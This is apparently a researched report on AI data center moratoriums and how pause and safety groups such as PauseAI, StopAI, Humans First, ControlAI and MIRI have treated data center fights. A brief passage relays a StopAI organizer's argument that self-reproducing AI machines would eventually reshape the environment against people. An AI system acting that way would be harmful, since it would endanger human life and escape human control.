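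| Yearly growth in compute (g) | Delay if f = 0.6% | Delay if f = 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 130 hours | 56 days |
| 2.5 | 58 hours | 25 days |
| 3.3 | 44 hours | 19 days |

Doubling every seven months means growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, though Epoch AI measured that rate for the largest single site, not for all compute. Growth may well slow. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites a stock market crash in November that wiped out about $3 trillion in value. It also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Slower growth increases the effect of each blocked project in the formula, but a developer that is short of money may have wanted to drop the project anyway.

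If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, Narayanan's delay of 5 to 10 hours would correspond to a ban that removed only 0.05% to 0.1% of compute. That is very little for a whole state if none of the blocked construction moves elsewhere. He may have had a small state in mind, or he may think progress depends only partly on compute.

The formula measures only a delay in compute, but AI also improves through better algorithms, which would keep coming. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, though, so a shortage would slow that work too. The formula also treats all compute as interchangeable. Losing 6% of the industry's inference capacity might not delay frontier training at all, while losing one of the dozen training campuses could set a single company back by months.

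The formula also leaves out whether chips or sites with enough power are in short supply. Canceling a building reduces computing capacity if sites are the bottleneck, but hardly at all if chips are, because the chips go into another building. The formula also covers only one ban at a time. The nine states in Cleanview's count would be much harder to get around if they all imposed long halts together.

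### Why a national halt with export controls would be different

A national moratorium would keep developers from moving projects to other states, and export controls would make it harder to build abroad with American chips. Masley names this combination as the main way his argument could be wrong. He thinks a national moratorium with strict export controls might count as good AI governance, though he isn't sure. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal bill that combines the two.

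A national halt would also stop compute from growing, rather than remove some compute once. Suppose, for illustration, that compute would have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year but is frozen for two years. Developers would end up with 16% of the compute they would otherwise have had, and the formula gives a delay of exactly two years. Each further year of the freeze adds another year of delay. The real delay would be shorter, because algorithms would improve in the meantime and companies would get more out of their existing chips. A halt that began later would also achieve less, since developers would start the freeze with far more compute.

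Purser doubts that even a national halt would work. She argues that nuclear nonproliferation has been fairly effective because weapons require rare materials that governments can control. A data center needs land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, and only the most advanced chips are easy to restrict. She expects construction to shift to countries with weaker rules, and cites a projection that capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts within five years.

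That projection is weaker evidence than it sounds. American developers started more than twice that much in a single quarter of 2026, so the Gulf states could not replace the American build-out any time soon, even if they could get the chips. Purser's long-run concern is harder to answer. She argues that sustained export controls push countries such as China to develop their own chips, which would gradually weaken the main tool the United States has for negotiating an international agreement. She also objects that the bill would use export controls to press other countries to meet labor and environmental demands, many of which have nothing to do with AI safety.

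PauseAI's treaty would need that kind of bargaining power to get reluctant countries to sign. Inspectors would also need to know where training happens. Masley points out that frontier models currently require a few enormous campuses, which are easy to spot from their heat. If local bans pushed companies to scatter their chips among many smaller buildings, a future treaty would be harder to enforce. A national halt carries less of that risk because it would leave existing campuses in place and stop companies from building smaller ones.

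### The case for a halt that saves little time

A supporter of a pause can accept all of this and still want a moratorium, because it may be more useful as leverage or as a precedent than as a delay. The leverage would come from the conditions for ending it. Under the federal bill, AI companies could not build data centers again until Congress passed a law requiring the government to review AI products before release. Companies that now lobby against such a law would have a reason to want one. But they could also spend money on getting the moratorium repealed, so the leverage would last only as long as Congress refused to repeal it.

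Most existing moratoriums offer no leverage of this kind over AI development. New York's halt, for instance, depends on a state study, not on what AI companies do about safety. Purser asks what lawmakers would do with the extra time, and would rather see Congress fund an AI safety institute that could require tests of frontier models. PauseAI's treaty addresses that question, since it would stop training until developers knew how to build safe systems.

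The argument from precedent is that a government that has halted one part of the AI industry will find it easier to halt another, because it will have shown voters, companies and other governments that a state can stop AI development. If the first law's stated purpose was to prevent dangerous AI, later lawmakers could extend it from buildings to chips and then to training. One reader who replied to Purser made the more modest argument that the federal bill introduces people who care about jobs or the environment to AI risk.

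There are some signs of such a shift. Krueger quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who after the November midterms put a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence at the top of her party's agenda. Sanders went from proposing a construction halt to proposing a superintelligence ban in less than six months. But before he introduced the first bill, he had discussed AI with Geoffrey Hinton and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, so he may have wanted both measures from the start. Governor Hochul's veto of the accuracy-warning bill is evidence against a shift.

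## How has PauseAI treated data center fights?

PauseAI has mostly stayed out of data center fights. There is no known evidence that PauseAI Global, PauseAI US or PauseAI UK has endorsed a moratorium, opposed a particular project or spoken at a local hearing, or that any of them has outright refused to get involved. The closest contact was a march in London on February 28, 2026, which PauseAI UK organized with groups that focus on AI's existing harms. Many of the marchers were worried about data centers.

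The table sorts the known statements and actions by the kind of evidence they provide.

| Who | Date | Statement or action | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | Undated, online by January 2026 | Suggested that supporters organize a joint protest at an AI data center | Endorsement of a tactic, but not of a moratorium |
| PauseAI UK | February 28, 2026 | Marched in London alongside data center opponents | Participation in a coalition, but not in a data center campaign |
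| Leaders of PauseAI Global and PauseAI UK | About June 2026 | Cited industry attacks on data center opponents as a reason not to look like a rebel group | Distancing, short of refusal |
| A founding director of PauseAI Australia | Mid-2026 | Described steering data center questions back to extinction risk | Personal view |
| PauseAI US | None | No statement found on the federal bill, local projects or environmental arguments | Position unknown |

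### What PauseAI Global has said

PauseAI Global's web page *Environmental impact of AI* describes the damage that data centers do. It opens with a quotation from Rupert Read, a former spokesperson for the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and most of it would fit in a climate campaign. The group writes that training a single model can use more electricity than 100 American homes use in a year, that data centers take billions of liters of drinking water for cooling, and that states are keeping coal plants open to supply them with power.

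The group also claims that data centers emit billions of tons of carbon dioxide. Published estimates of their yearly emissions are usually in the hundreds of millions of tons, so this is probably an exaggeration.

PauseAI describes a cycle in which companies use AI to automate work, spend the profits on more data centers and then automate more work. The page doesn't mention human extinction, PauseAI's main concern. It ends with three suggestions for supporters, graded by difficulty. The easy one is to listen to researchers who study AI's pollution, and the intermediate one is to talk with climate activists about shared concerns. The last, which PauseAI labels a "game changer", is to organize a shared protest at an AI data center.

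That is an endorsement of protesting at data centers and working with climate groups, but PauseAI doesn't name a project or ask for a moratorium. Supporters who took up the idea would have to decide for themselves what to demand.

PauseAI does not seem to have taken up data center fights. In a January 2026 index of its website, it listed protests outside Microsoft's office in Brussels, OpenAI in San Francisco, Google DeepMind in London, the United Nations in New York and several government buildings and summits. It gave no data center as a protest location and listed no page about a data center campaign. A local PauseAI group could still have joined a data center fight without the website mentioning it.

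By the summer, PauseAI's leaders were more cautious about this kind of alliance. Maxime Fournes, chief executive of PauseAI Global, and Matilda da Rui, deputy director of PauseAI UK, set out the organization's strategy in an appeal to donors from about June 2026, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They state that the appeal doesn't cover PauseAI US.

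They borrow a scheme from the social movement strategist Bill Moyer, who argued that lasting movements need people in four roles:

- Citizens understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal.
- Reformers work inside institutions, for example by drafting policy.
- Rebels force the issue onto the public agenda through opposition and defiance.
- Change agents organize ordinary people into a lasting political force.

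Da Rui and Fournes see PauseAI as a change agent and think people often mistake it for a rebel because it holds protests. They write that the rebels in AI are groups that build on general anti-AI sentiment.

They bring up data center opponents to explain why the mistake is becoming more harmful. They write that parts of the industry are trying to "paint data centre NIMBY groups as saboteurs or foreign plants" (NIMBY stands for "not in my backyard"). If the public took PauseAI for a rebel group, PauseAI would lose credibility and ordinary citizens would find it harder to voice concern about AI.

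This position leaves room to work with data center campaigns. Da Rui and Fournes don't claim that the industry's accusations are true or that the campaigners are wrong. They rule out alliances with anyone they expect to foster violence or to use tactics that would undermine PauseAI's goals, which hardly describes the Wake County residents who gathered petitions and went to public meetings. But they also don't want people to see PauseAI as hostile to technology, so they want it to keep its distance from general anti-AI sentiment, which would be easy to find at many data center protests.

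The environmental page and the donor appeal are hard to reconcile, and they probably come from different periods. Until late 2025, a leadership team of around twenty people shaped PauseAI's direction. A small professional team has since replaced it and may never have reviewed the older page.

Da Rui and Fournes's theory of political influence helps explain why joining data center fights is both appealing and risky for PauseAI. They think politicians ignore AI risk because no organized group of voters demands action. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference in February but asked for more public support. Data center opponents already put organized pressure on officials in hundreds of American communities. But da Rui and Fournes think politicians also respond to whether a movement's supporters name the same problem and ask for the same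 solution. People who came to protest about water and electricity bills would increase PauseAI's numbers but make its message less consistent.

PauseAI has accepted a similar risk on another issue. Its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" uses fear of unemployment to start conversations about catastrophic risk. In France, the campaign brought in six partner organizations, held simultaneous demonstrations in three places and sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. There is no known comparable PauseAI effort on data centers.

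Da Rui and Fournes don't compare the two issues, but one difference may matter. A pause on development would directly address fears about job loss, because more capable AI would threaten more jobs. It would do much less for people who live next to a data center that runs existing models.

National chapters could go further than PauseAI Global has, since they set their own strategy within the common charter. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, replying to the donor appeal, estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI. When data center construction comes up, the director wrote, "we try to stick to facts and always bring things back to x-risk", meaning the risk of human extinction. This is one volunteer's account of how one chapter talks to politicians and journalists, so it doesn't commit the rest of PauseAI.

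### The London march

PauseAI UK organized the London march with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against the harm existing AI products do to society. Extinction Rebellion co-founder Frieda Lurken and former film story editor Harry Atkinson started Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the group wants legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public would decide how AI should develop. The campaign groups Assemble and Mad Youth Organise also took part in the march.

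In its invitation, PauseAI called the event the first coalition march of AI activist groups. It demanded that the chief executive of every AI company publicly support "a pause in principle", meaning that the company would pause if every other developer did so at the same time and independent auditors checked that each company and country was complying. PauseAI saw such statements as a first step toward a treaty.

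A chief executive could agree to the demand and keep developing more powerful models until every rival was ready to stop. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support such a pause, and PauseAI's organizers told supporters they had "one down, two to go", the two being the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. The demand did not concern data centers, so all three companies could have met it without canceling any.

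The marchers walked from OpenAI's London office through the King's Cross area, past Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, briefly stopping traffic on a main road. Afterward, many attended an assembly where small groups discussed their fears about AI. The organizers had planned a legal, family-friendly event and coordinated it with the police.

PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people. Transformer similarly estimated 300 at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of marching with "thousands", but no other account gives a figure close to that.

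The speakers had different concerns. PauseAI's organizing director, Irina Tavera, warned about autonomous weapons and argued that countries could cooperate on AI as they had on nuclear weapons. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, the emcee asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies with their jobs, their data and their children, and they shouted "no" each time.

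Many in the crowd were not AI safety activists. A children's book author or illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician suggested that governments license only legitimate uses of AI. The marchers Transformer asked about Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon that week hadn't been following it. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, was closer to PauseAI's usual supporters. He doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but feared that future ones might lead to human extinction.

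The marchers talked about the environment more than most other subjects, and they often mentioned data centers and water. Some had probably come through environmental groups. Organizers said that Global Action Plan, the charity behind the British petition against "dirty" data centers, supported the march. It also coordinated several demonstrations against data centers around the country that weekend.

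In the passage Transformer quotes, Fournes listed the marchers' concerns outside Google DeepMind as safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art and human dignity, but didn't mention the environment. He told the crowd they had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down". That phrase was looser than PauseAI's usual call for a pause and easier for people with other concerns to accept.

One conversation suggests why data centers might be useful to a group like PauseAI. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a media volunteer describes meeting a passerby who asked about her biggest fears. She thought first of warfare and surveillance, but these seemed hard to explain to a stranger in the middle of a march, so she began with something more tangible, the energy and water that data centers use. Data centers were a good way to start the conversation, but the man, a lawyer, was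 worried about his own job because AI sometimes wrote better than he did.

Some people who weren't at the London march may have taken it for a data center protest. PauseAI hadn't mentioned data centers in its invitation or press release, but the photo agency SOPA Images published Loredana Sangiuliano's pictures of the march, in *‘March Against The Machines’ in London, UK*, with a caption stating that activist groups had "protested against data centre expansion". The caption links the march to climate, energy and communities but doesn't mention a pause or superintelligence.

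This was only one caption, and other coverage was better for PauseAI. Da Rui and Fournes write that several international news outlets illustrated stories about public concern over AI with pictures of placards demanding a pause.

### What each side gained and conceded

Joining with Pull the Plug in February gave PauseAI a much larger crowd than its protest the previous summer, which had attracted only a few dozen people. PauseAI UK thinks the two groups contributed equal numbers, which would mean about 150 each. If so, PauseAI's own turnout had grown several times over, and the coalition doubled it. PauseAI also kept its own demand as the protest's official one and got coverage from the BBC and MIT Technology Review.

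In return, PauseAI gave up some control over what people heard. Transformer's reporter heard its leaders speak about existential risk, but a marcher who generally supports the group complained that a PauseAI representative's speech did not mention it. PauseAI had more than one speaker, so both accounts could be right. The marcher had noticed the same omission in PauseAI's campaigns to contact British members of Parliament, so the coalition may not have been the only cause.

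Pull the Plug made its public debut at the biggest AI protest Britain had seen, a few months after the group was founded. The day ended with a non-binding discussion modeled on a citizens' assembly. But the official demand concerned future AI systems, and a pause in principle wouldn't remove any of the products that Pull the Plug considers harmful. Lurken told Transformer that campaigners could discuss both current harms and less likely but very serious future scenarios without setting one against the other.

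The organizers also disagree with at least one participant about whether the march changed anyone's mind. Da Rui and Fournes claim that people who had come because of current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly. The marcher who complained about the speech recalls that people shared their worries at tables of about eight, and one person from each table then read out a summary. In this marcher's account, several tables listed extinction because some people there already believed in it. The organizing groups had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began.

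The marcher's account is more detailed, and da Rui and Fournes made their claim while asking donors for money. If the marcher is right, the march brought people worried about water, jobs and copyright together with people worried about extinction, but it didn't persuade the first group to want a pause.

People who joined the march because of data centers gained the least. Their concerns were prominent in the crowd, and an environmental charity supported the march, but the official demand included nothing about where companies build or how much power and water they use. But they gave up very little by supporting the march, since nobody asked them to soften their position on data centers.

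PauseAI UK has kept data centers out of its own program since then. It presents itself as a movement about human-level and superhuman AI, and it treats job losses and autonomous weapons as issues that can lead people to worry about extinction. In spring 2026, its main legislative campaigns were for a proposed law on AI companies' liability and amendments to a cybersecurity bill. Its director, Joseph Miller, has made no known statement on data centers.

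PauseAI UK knows that a broad coalition can blur its message. It thinks watering down its demands would often help in the short term but reduce its long-term impact, and it sees having its main demand in its name as a safeguard. The photo caption suggests that this safeguard has limits, because journalists and picture agencies decide for themselves what a protest is about.

### PauseAI US and the federal moratorium bill

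PauseAI US had the most obvious opportunity to take a position, since most data center fights are in the United States. Bernie Sanders's office described the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill in language similar to PauseAI's, as a pause that would "ensure the safety of humanity". There is no known PauseAI US statement for or against the bill, and no known record of its volunteers joining a protest at a data center site.

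This silence is more noticeable because PauseAI US held its first national lobbying conference in Washington from April 11 to 14, less than three weeks after the bill's announcement. Volunteers came to learn how to lobby and to meet their elected officials. An attendee's *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes the training, a protest and advocacy for a treaty. PauseAI US planned the event before the bill was announced, since applications closed in February, but some volunteers may have raised the bill in their meetings.

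On its donation page, PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. It argues that laws will depend on constituents speaking "plainly and directly" to their representatives about the risk of human extinction. Most data center campaigns instead build support around electricity bills and water.

PauseAI US also has little capacity for local fights. Alvaro Cuba, its development director, wrote in mid-2026 that it had three employees and that its top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts. By then Data Center Watch was counting more than 800 local opposition groups. Even a sympathetic organization with three employees could send staff to only a few planning meetings, though volunteers could attend on their own.

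Holly Elmore, the executive director, may have discussed the subject in an interview, in a newsletter or on social media. In most organizations, a director's social media posts could count as personal opinion, but a critic of Elmore's, replying to da Rui and Fournes, quotes her as writing that "my tweets do represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to evince". If she has endorsed or rejected the bill in her posts, it would be reasonable to treat that as more than a private opinion.

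PauseAI US could have good reasons to endorse the bill or not to. The bill might be a useful first step because it would require a federal safety review. But it wouldn't stop training, and endorsing its conditions on union jobs and climate might make it harder to win over Republican offices. It isn't clear whether PauseAI US has weighed these arguments.

### The European protests of November 2026

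There is no evidence that any part of PauseAI took part in the Stop Dirty Data Centres protests on November 6 and 7, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Protesters storm Microsoft AI data center construction site* (2026) reports that the coalition planned actions at 85 locations in 16 countries, and it doesn't name PauseAI as a participant. A local PauseAI group could easily have joined one without being reported. PauseAI has chapters in Britain and Spain, where the campaign held events in London and Madrid, and Global Action Plan connects the campaign to the February march.

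PauseAI almost certainly had no official role in the most widely reported protest, the break-in at Microsoft's construction site in Amsterdam, because PauseAI Global avoids any association with illegal action and requires its chapters to stay nonviolent. Under those rules, PauseAI volunteers could still have joined the legal events, such as the march in Dublin.

The coalition's concerns about jobs, water and the power of big technology companies overlap with those of the London marchers. It also says it isn't against progress and doesn't want to close existing data centers, a position that should be acceptable to a group worried about looking anti-technology.

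PauseAI UK was preparing its own march for November 21, two weeks after the European protests. In the spring it had aimed to make its next protest at least twice as large as February's.

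## How have StopAI and Humans First treated data center fights?

StopAI has stayed almost entirely out of data center fights and has no known position on a national moratorium. Humans First, a conservative group, coordinated the nationwide data center protests of July 2026 but opposes a national moratorium.

### StopAI's protests at OpenAI

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were both involved in PauseAI before they founded StopAI. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US says she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law in protests, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). StopAI has since protested mainly at AI company offices, especially OpenAI's. Police arrested Reichstadter and two other members there in February 2025, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. That September, he was one of three people who went on hunger strike outside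 AI company offices.

StopAI has at least considered data centers as targets. Before a blockade of OpenAI in October 2024, it claimed in a press release that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI development by repeatedly blocking the entrances of AI company offices and data centers. One of its organizers was more modest in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), writing that a blockade could trouble OpenAI and attract attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities acting together to restrict its data, labor, uses and hardware.

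Campaigns against data centers could fit that strategy, since they restrict hardware. But StopAI is not known to have protested at a data center or endorsed a moratorium. The reason may be that data centers usually stand on fenced private land, while the organizer believed that OpenAI's gates opened onto a public sidewalk, where protesters could sit without trespassing.

The usual environmental objections to data centers play a small part in the organizer's post, which calls OpenAI's technology an "energy-sucking monstrosity". Its main argument is that machines able to maintain and reproduce themselves would eventually make the environment unlivable for people. AI hardware can survive temperatures and chemicals that would kill people. The machines that made the most copies of themselves would become the most common, and they would gradually change their surroundings to suit their own needs.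 The organizer thinks no method of control could prevent this forever, and therefore puts the long-term risk of human extinction above 99%. One reader replied that only a fringe minority believes that figure, even among people worried about AI risk.

### StopAI's rule on nonviolence

The organizer wrote that StopAI refuses to work with activists who plan anything violent. For the 2024 blockade, members intended to sit in front of OpenAI's gate, accept arrest and return after their release. They would plead necessity in court, the defense that a person committed a crime in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. They planned to testify about imminent harms as well as extinction. StopAI hoped that winning would leave it free to block data centers too.

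In November 2025 a man from the San Francisco public defender's office went on stage at an event with OpenAI's Sam Altman to serve Altman a trial subpoena. StopAI claimed the man was its public defender. No known ruling accepts StopAI's necessity defense.

Later that month OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Fortune reports that callers had told police Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's San Francisco offices and "murder people". StopAI broke with Kirchner and said in a statement, reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, that it was "deeply committed to nonviolence" and to protecting human life.

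StopAI had no record of protesting at data centers before the break, so the break had no visible effect on its willingness to do so. Its rule would still allow members to block a data center entrance peacefully. But the case probably made StopAI a less attractive ally for residents trying to persuade a county board. Fortune brought the case up again in April 2026, when it examined StopAI and PauseAI after an attack at Altman's home.

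### Who started and funded Humans First

Humans First had much closer ties to AI safety organizations than its conservative image suggests. Joe Allen covered AI for *War Room*, the program hosted by Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. He wanted to bring conservatives and disaffected liberals into a movement against AI, though he thought many warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen began discussing the idea in summer 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Zhang and a CAIS colleague incorporated Humans First in California in January 2026.

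Humans First launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan organization with a conservative and a progressive wing. Amy Kremer led the conservative wing, and the organizer Alexander McCoy led the progressive one. Kremer had been an early leader of the Tea Party, the populist conservative movement of 2009. She also helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6 attack on the Capitol, though she took no part in the attack. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the AI safety group Alliance for Secure AI, had recommended her to people at CAIS.

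The early campaign was about AI in general. More than fifty people came to a town hall in Manhattan that March, and Spitfire News reported that the audience seemed to lean liberal. The organizers wanted politicians to refuse money from eleven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir, and from their largest investors. They also suggested that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone.

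The nonpartisan version lasted only a few weeks. In April Humans First became a purely conservative organization with Kremer as chair, and Allen left because he objected to the split. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that left and right use different language and organize differently (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). Transformer suspects that criticism from allies of the AI industry, who had portrayed Humans First as a front for effective altruism, also played a significant role. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and its donors fund much AI safety work.

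The only funding for Humans First that journalists have confirmed is a loan from CAIS. Humans First had not repaid it by the summer, and Kremer declined to say how much it was. The group didn't answer Transformer's question about other funders.

The Washington Examiner reports that Humans First's early money came from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which is backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Kremer denies taking any money from him. The evidence supports only an indirect link. Open Philanthropy gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, and CAIS later lent Humans First an unknown sum. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.

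### The protests of July 18

Humans First turned to data centers in June, when it announced a national day of protest with rallies in at least 13 places. Kremer called data centers the top issue angering the conservative base, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*. By July 18 this had grown to 142 protests in 42 states. Texas had the most with 18, followed by Georgia with 11 and California with eight.

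Nobody published a total attendance, and the protests that journalists described were small. About a dozen people came in Atlanta, another dozen in Tyler, Texas, and more than 30 in Kenilworth, New Jersey. An organizer counted about 50 in California's Imperial County. If every protest had drawn between 12 and 50 people, the total would have been roughly 1,700 to 7,100. This range is very rough, because these four protests may not be typical. Even the low end is more than five times the turnout at PauseAI's London march in February.

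Steidler, a skeptic, thought the day fell well short of its publicity. In *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*, he writes that he found no protest in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the country's highest concentration of data centers. He drove nearly an hour to one in Charles Town, West Virginia, and judged that Humans First was at best "off to a slow start".

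Local people did much of the work. Renee Spaziani was already fighting CoreWeave's planned data center in Kenilworth when she saw a Facebook ad for the day of protest. Humans First had invited local groups to sign up, though Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for the ad. Spaziani learned of Kremer's part in the January 6 rally from a journalist on the day of the protest. Most of the protesters who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First except its name, and they included Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties.

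The 142 protests are therefore better evidence of how many local campaigners were willing to protest on a shared date than of how many members Humans First has. The mixture of politics also gave conservative critics grounds to attack the group. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* accuses it of posing as conservative while using a left-wing network to organize its protests.

### Why Humans First opposes a moratorium

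Humans First writes "We do not support a national data center moratorium" in *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, which appears to be a preview version of its data center website. The group describes itself there as "pro-innovation" and wants Americans to have the right to protect their communities and states. Its main complaint is that developers build in secret, without residents' informed consent. That complaint would no longer apply if residents learned the terms and agreed to them.

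The protest organizers made similar demands in July. They wanted transparency, protection for water and other resources, benefits such as well-paid union jobs, and a way to hold developers to their promises.

Kremer and some of the organizers also rejected moratoriums like New York's statewide halt. This is harder to reconcile with their support for local decisions, because a state government made that decision. A town that votes for its own moratorium is also making a local decision, and Humans First has no known position on such votes. Its website celebrates canceled projects and the limits communities have won on water use, noise and pollution.

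Party politics probably contributed to this position, since the national bill and New York's halt both came from Trump's opponents. Kremer wants to change Trump's mind about AI and believes he "can be moved on issues". By opposing moratoriums, she can ask his supporters to fight a particular data center without asking them to join a Democratic campaign or oppose the industry's growth.

Some people protesting under the Humans First name wanted more than community control. Transformer describes the Kenilworth crowd as united in wanting data center development to stop immediately. Community control would let developers build wherever residents agreed, so it would probably slow frontier AI even less than a statewide halt.

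### Is Humans First a pause group?

Like PauseAI, Humans First relies on protest and volunteers, but it doesn't ask companies to stop developing more capable AI. Its main demand on advanced AI is that the government test and approve the most powerful models before release. More than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon and Steinhauser, made that request in a May letter to the president, first reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

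About three dozen church leaders also signed, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The signers warned of threats to cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, elections and biosecurity. They also wrote that America should lead the world in AI innovation, which supporters of a pause would be unlikely to say. Like the product review in the federal moratorium bill, their proposal would not cover training. Approval could still delay a release for a long time if regulators set a demanding standard.

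Humans First does raise catastrophic risk in its data center campaign. On its website, the group lists seven risks of AI, with "existential risk" last, after surveillance, job loss, harm to children and other concerns. It also says that companies are training AI systems in facilities that communities never agreed to host. Kremer mentioned "dangerous AI systems" being built inside data centers when she announced the July protests.

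Several people in AI safety have treated Humans First as an ally. Jason Hausenloy, who leads policy at CAIS, praised its focus on "everyday Americans", speaking for himself. A co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called one of its meetings at Harvard "hopeful stuff". Attack of the Fanboy reports that Allen attended a meeting of people from across the political spectrum that Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, helped organize. None of this shows that these people or their organizations helped plan the July protests.

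| | StopAI | Humans First |
|---|---|---|
| Target | AI company offices, mainly OpenAI's | Data centers and, through lobbying, the White House and Congress |
| Demand on advanced AI | A permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI | Government testing and approval before release |
| Demand on data centers | None known | Transparency and community consent, without a national moratorium |
| Tactics | Blockades, arrests and court cases | Local rallies, town halls, open letters and lobbying |
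| Audience | People willing to join or support civil disobedience over AI | Mainly conservatives, though anyone may take part |

Humans First planned to expand its campaign with a September bus tour against data centers and more training for local organizers. Its leaders hope that anger about data centers will also build support on the right for AI safety. It's unclear how often that happens. When a reporter asked about Kremer, Spaziani replied, "My focus is on opposing the data center."

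## How do policy-focused safety organizations differ?

Policy-focused safety organizations mostly campaign for laws or treaties on AI itself, and only two of the six best known have taken a clear position on data centers. ControlAI opposes a ban on building them in the United States. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, helps residents and officials negotiate over local projects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute have no known position on local disputes or on the federal moratorium bill. The views of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Encode on data centers are unknown.

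These organizations aren't necessarily more moderate than the pause groups. MIRI, for example, wants tighter limits on AI training than PauseAI does.

### ControlAI's case against a construction ban

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour write on ControlAI's behalf that "we do not support a domestic ban on the construction of datacenters". ControlAI had published the statement by April 30, 2026, about five weeks after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced a federal bill proposing this kind of ban. The statement doesn't name the bill.

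Leahy and Alfour argue that a ban on new data centers wouldn't stop companies from building superintelligence. A company that couldn't build new data centers would spend the money on better algorithms and run them in the data centers it already owns. Their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that may have cost about $43,000 to train originally. Training an equivalent model now costs about $73.

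That is a nearly 600-fold drop in cost. Better algorithms explain only part of it, because chips have also become faster and cheaper. Repeating an old result is also much easier than building a model better than any that exists.

Companies could also build abroad, and Leahy and Alfour mention the United Arab Emirates and China as possibilities. They cite a New Yorker report that Greg Brockman once suggested enriching OpenAI by starting a bidding war among world powers. If every American company stopped, foreign ones such as Alibaba could continue.

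The federal bill's export ban partly answers the point about moving abroad. Leahy and Alfour don't consider a construction ban combined with such controls. But the controls wouldn't stop Alibaba from using Chinese chips, so the objection about foreign developers still applies.

ControlAI's other argument is that a construction ban would be "unilateral disarmament". Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its precursors (the chips, tools and existing AI systems that companies need to develop it). They think a country would be right to ban superintelligence on its own, because an uncontrollable system threatens whoever builds it. But precursors are also useful to armies, scientists and programmers, so a country that gave them up alone would weaken itself and have to hope its rivals followed.

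ControlAI wants countries to regulate precursors together. It recommends agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, with mutual inspections and penalties for cheating. Penalties could include export controls on countries that build data centers above a certain level. So ControlAI would accept limits on data centers as part of a deal that also bound China.

ControlAI has no known statement on local data center fights. Its first argument applies even more strongly to a county than to a country, since a county's ban is easier to get around. Its disarmament argument hardly applies, because the United States loses little when a town in Wisconsin turns a developer away. ControlAI could therefore ignore local campaigns without opposing them.

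### How MIRI would control data centers

MIRI has published a detailed plan for putting AI data centers under international control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would limit training by the number of operations involved:

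- Training above 10^22 operations would need a report to an international body and approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Post-training, which improves a model after its main training, could not exceed 10^23 operations.
- No training of any kind could exceed 10^24 operations.

The highest limit on training compute in MIRI's proposed treaty is a tenth of the one in PauseAI's 2024 proposal. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, starting with GPT-4, and the treaty would prohibit repeating any of those training runs.

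The treaty would also require anyone who owns more than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips designed for AI), or the equivalent in other chips, to move them into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own that many. There would have to be few enough facilities for inspectors to monitor, and any facility that couldn't show its chips weren't being used for banned training or research would have to close.

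The chip limit supports the training limits. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running continuously would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could easily evade the reporting rule but would find it hard to train a banned model.

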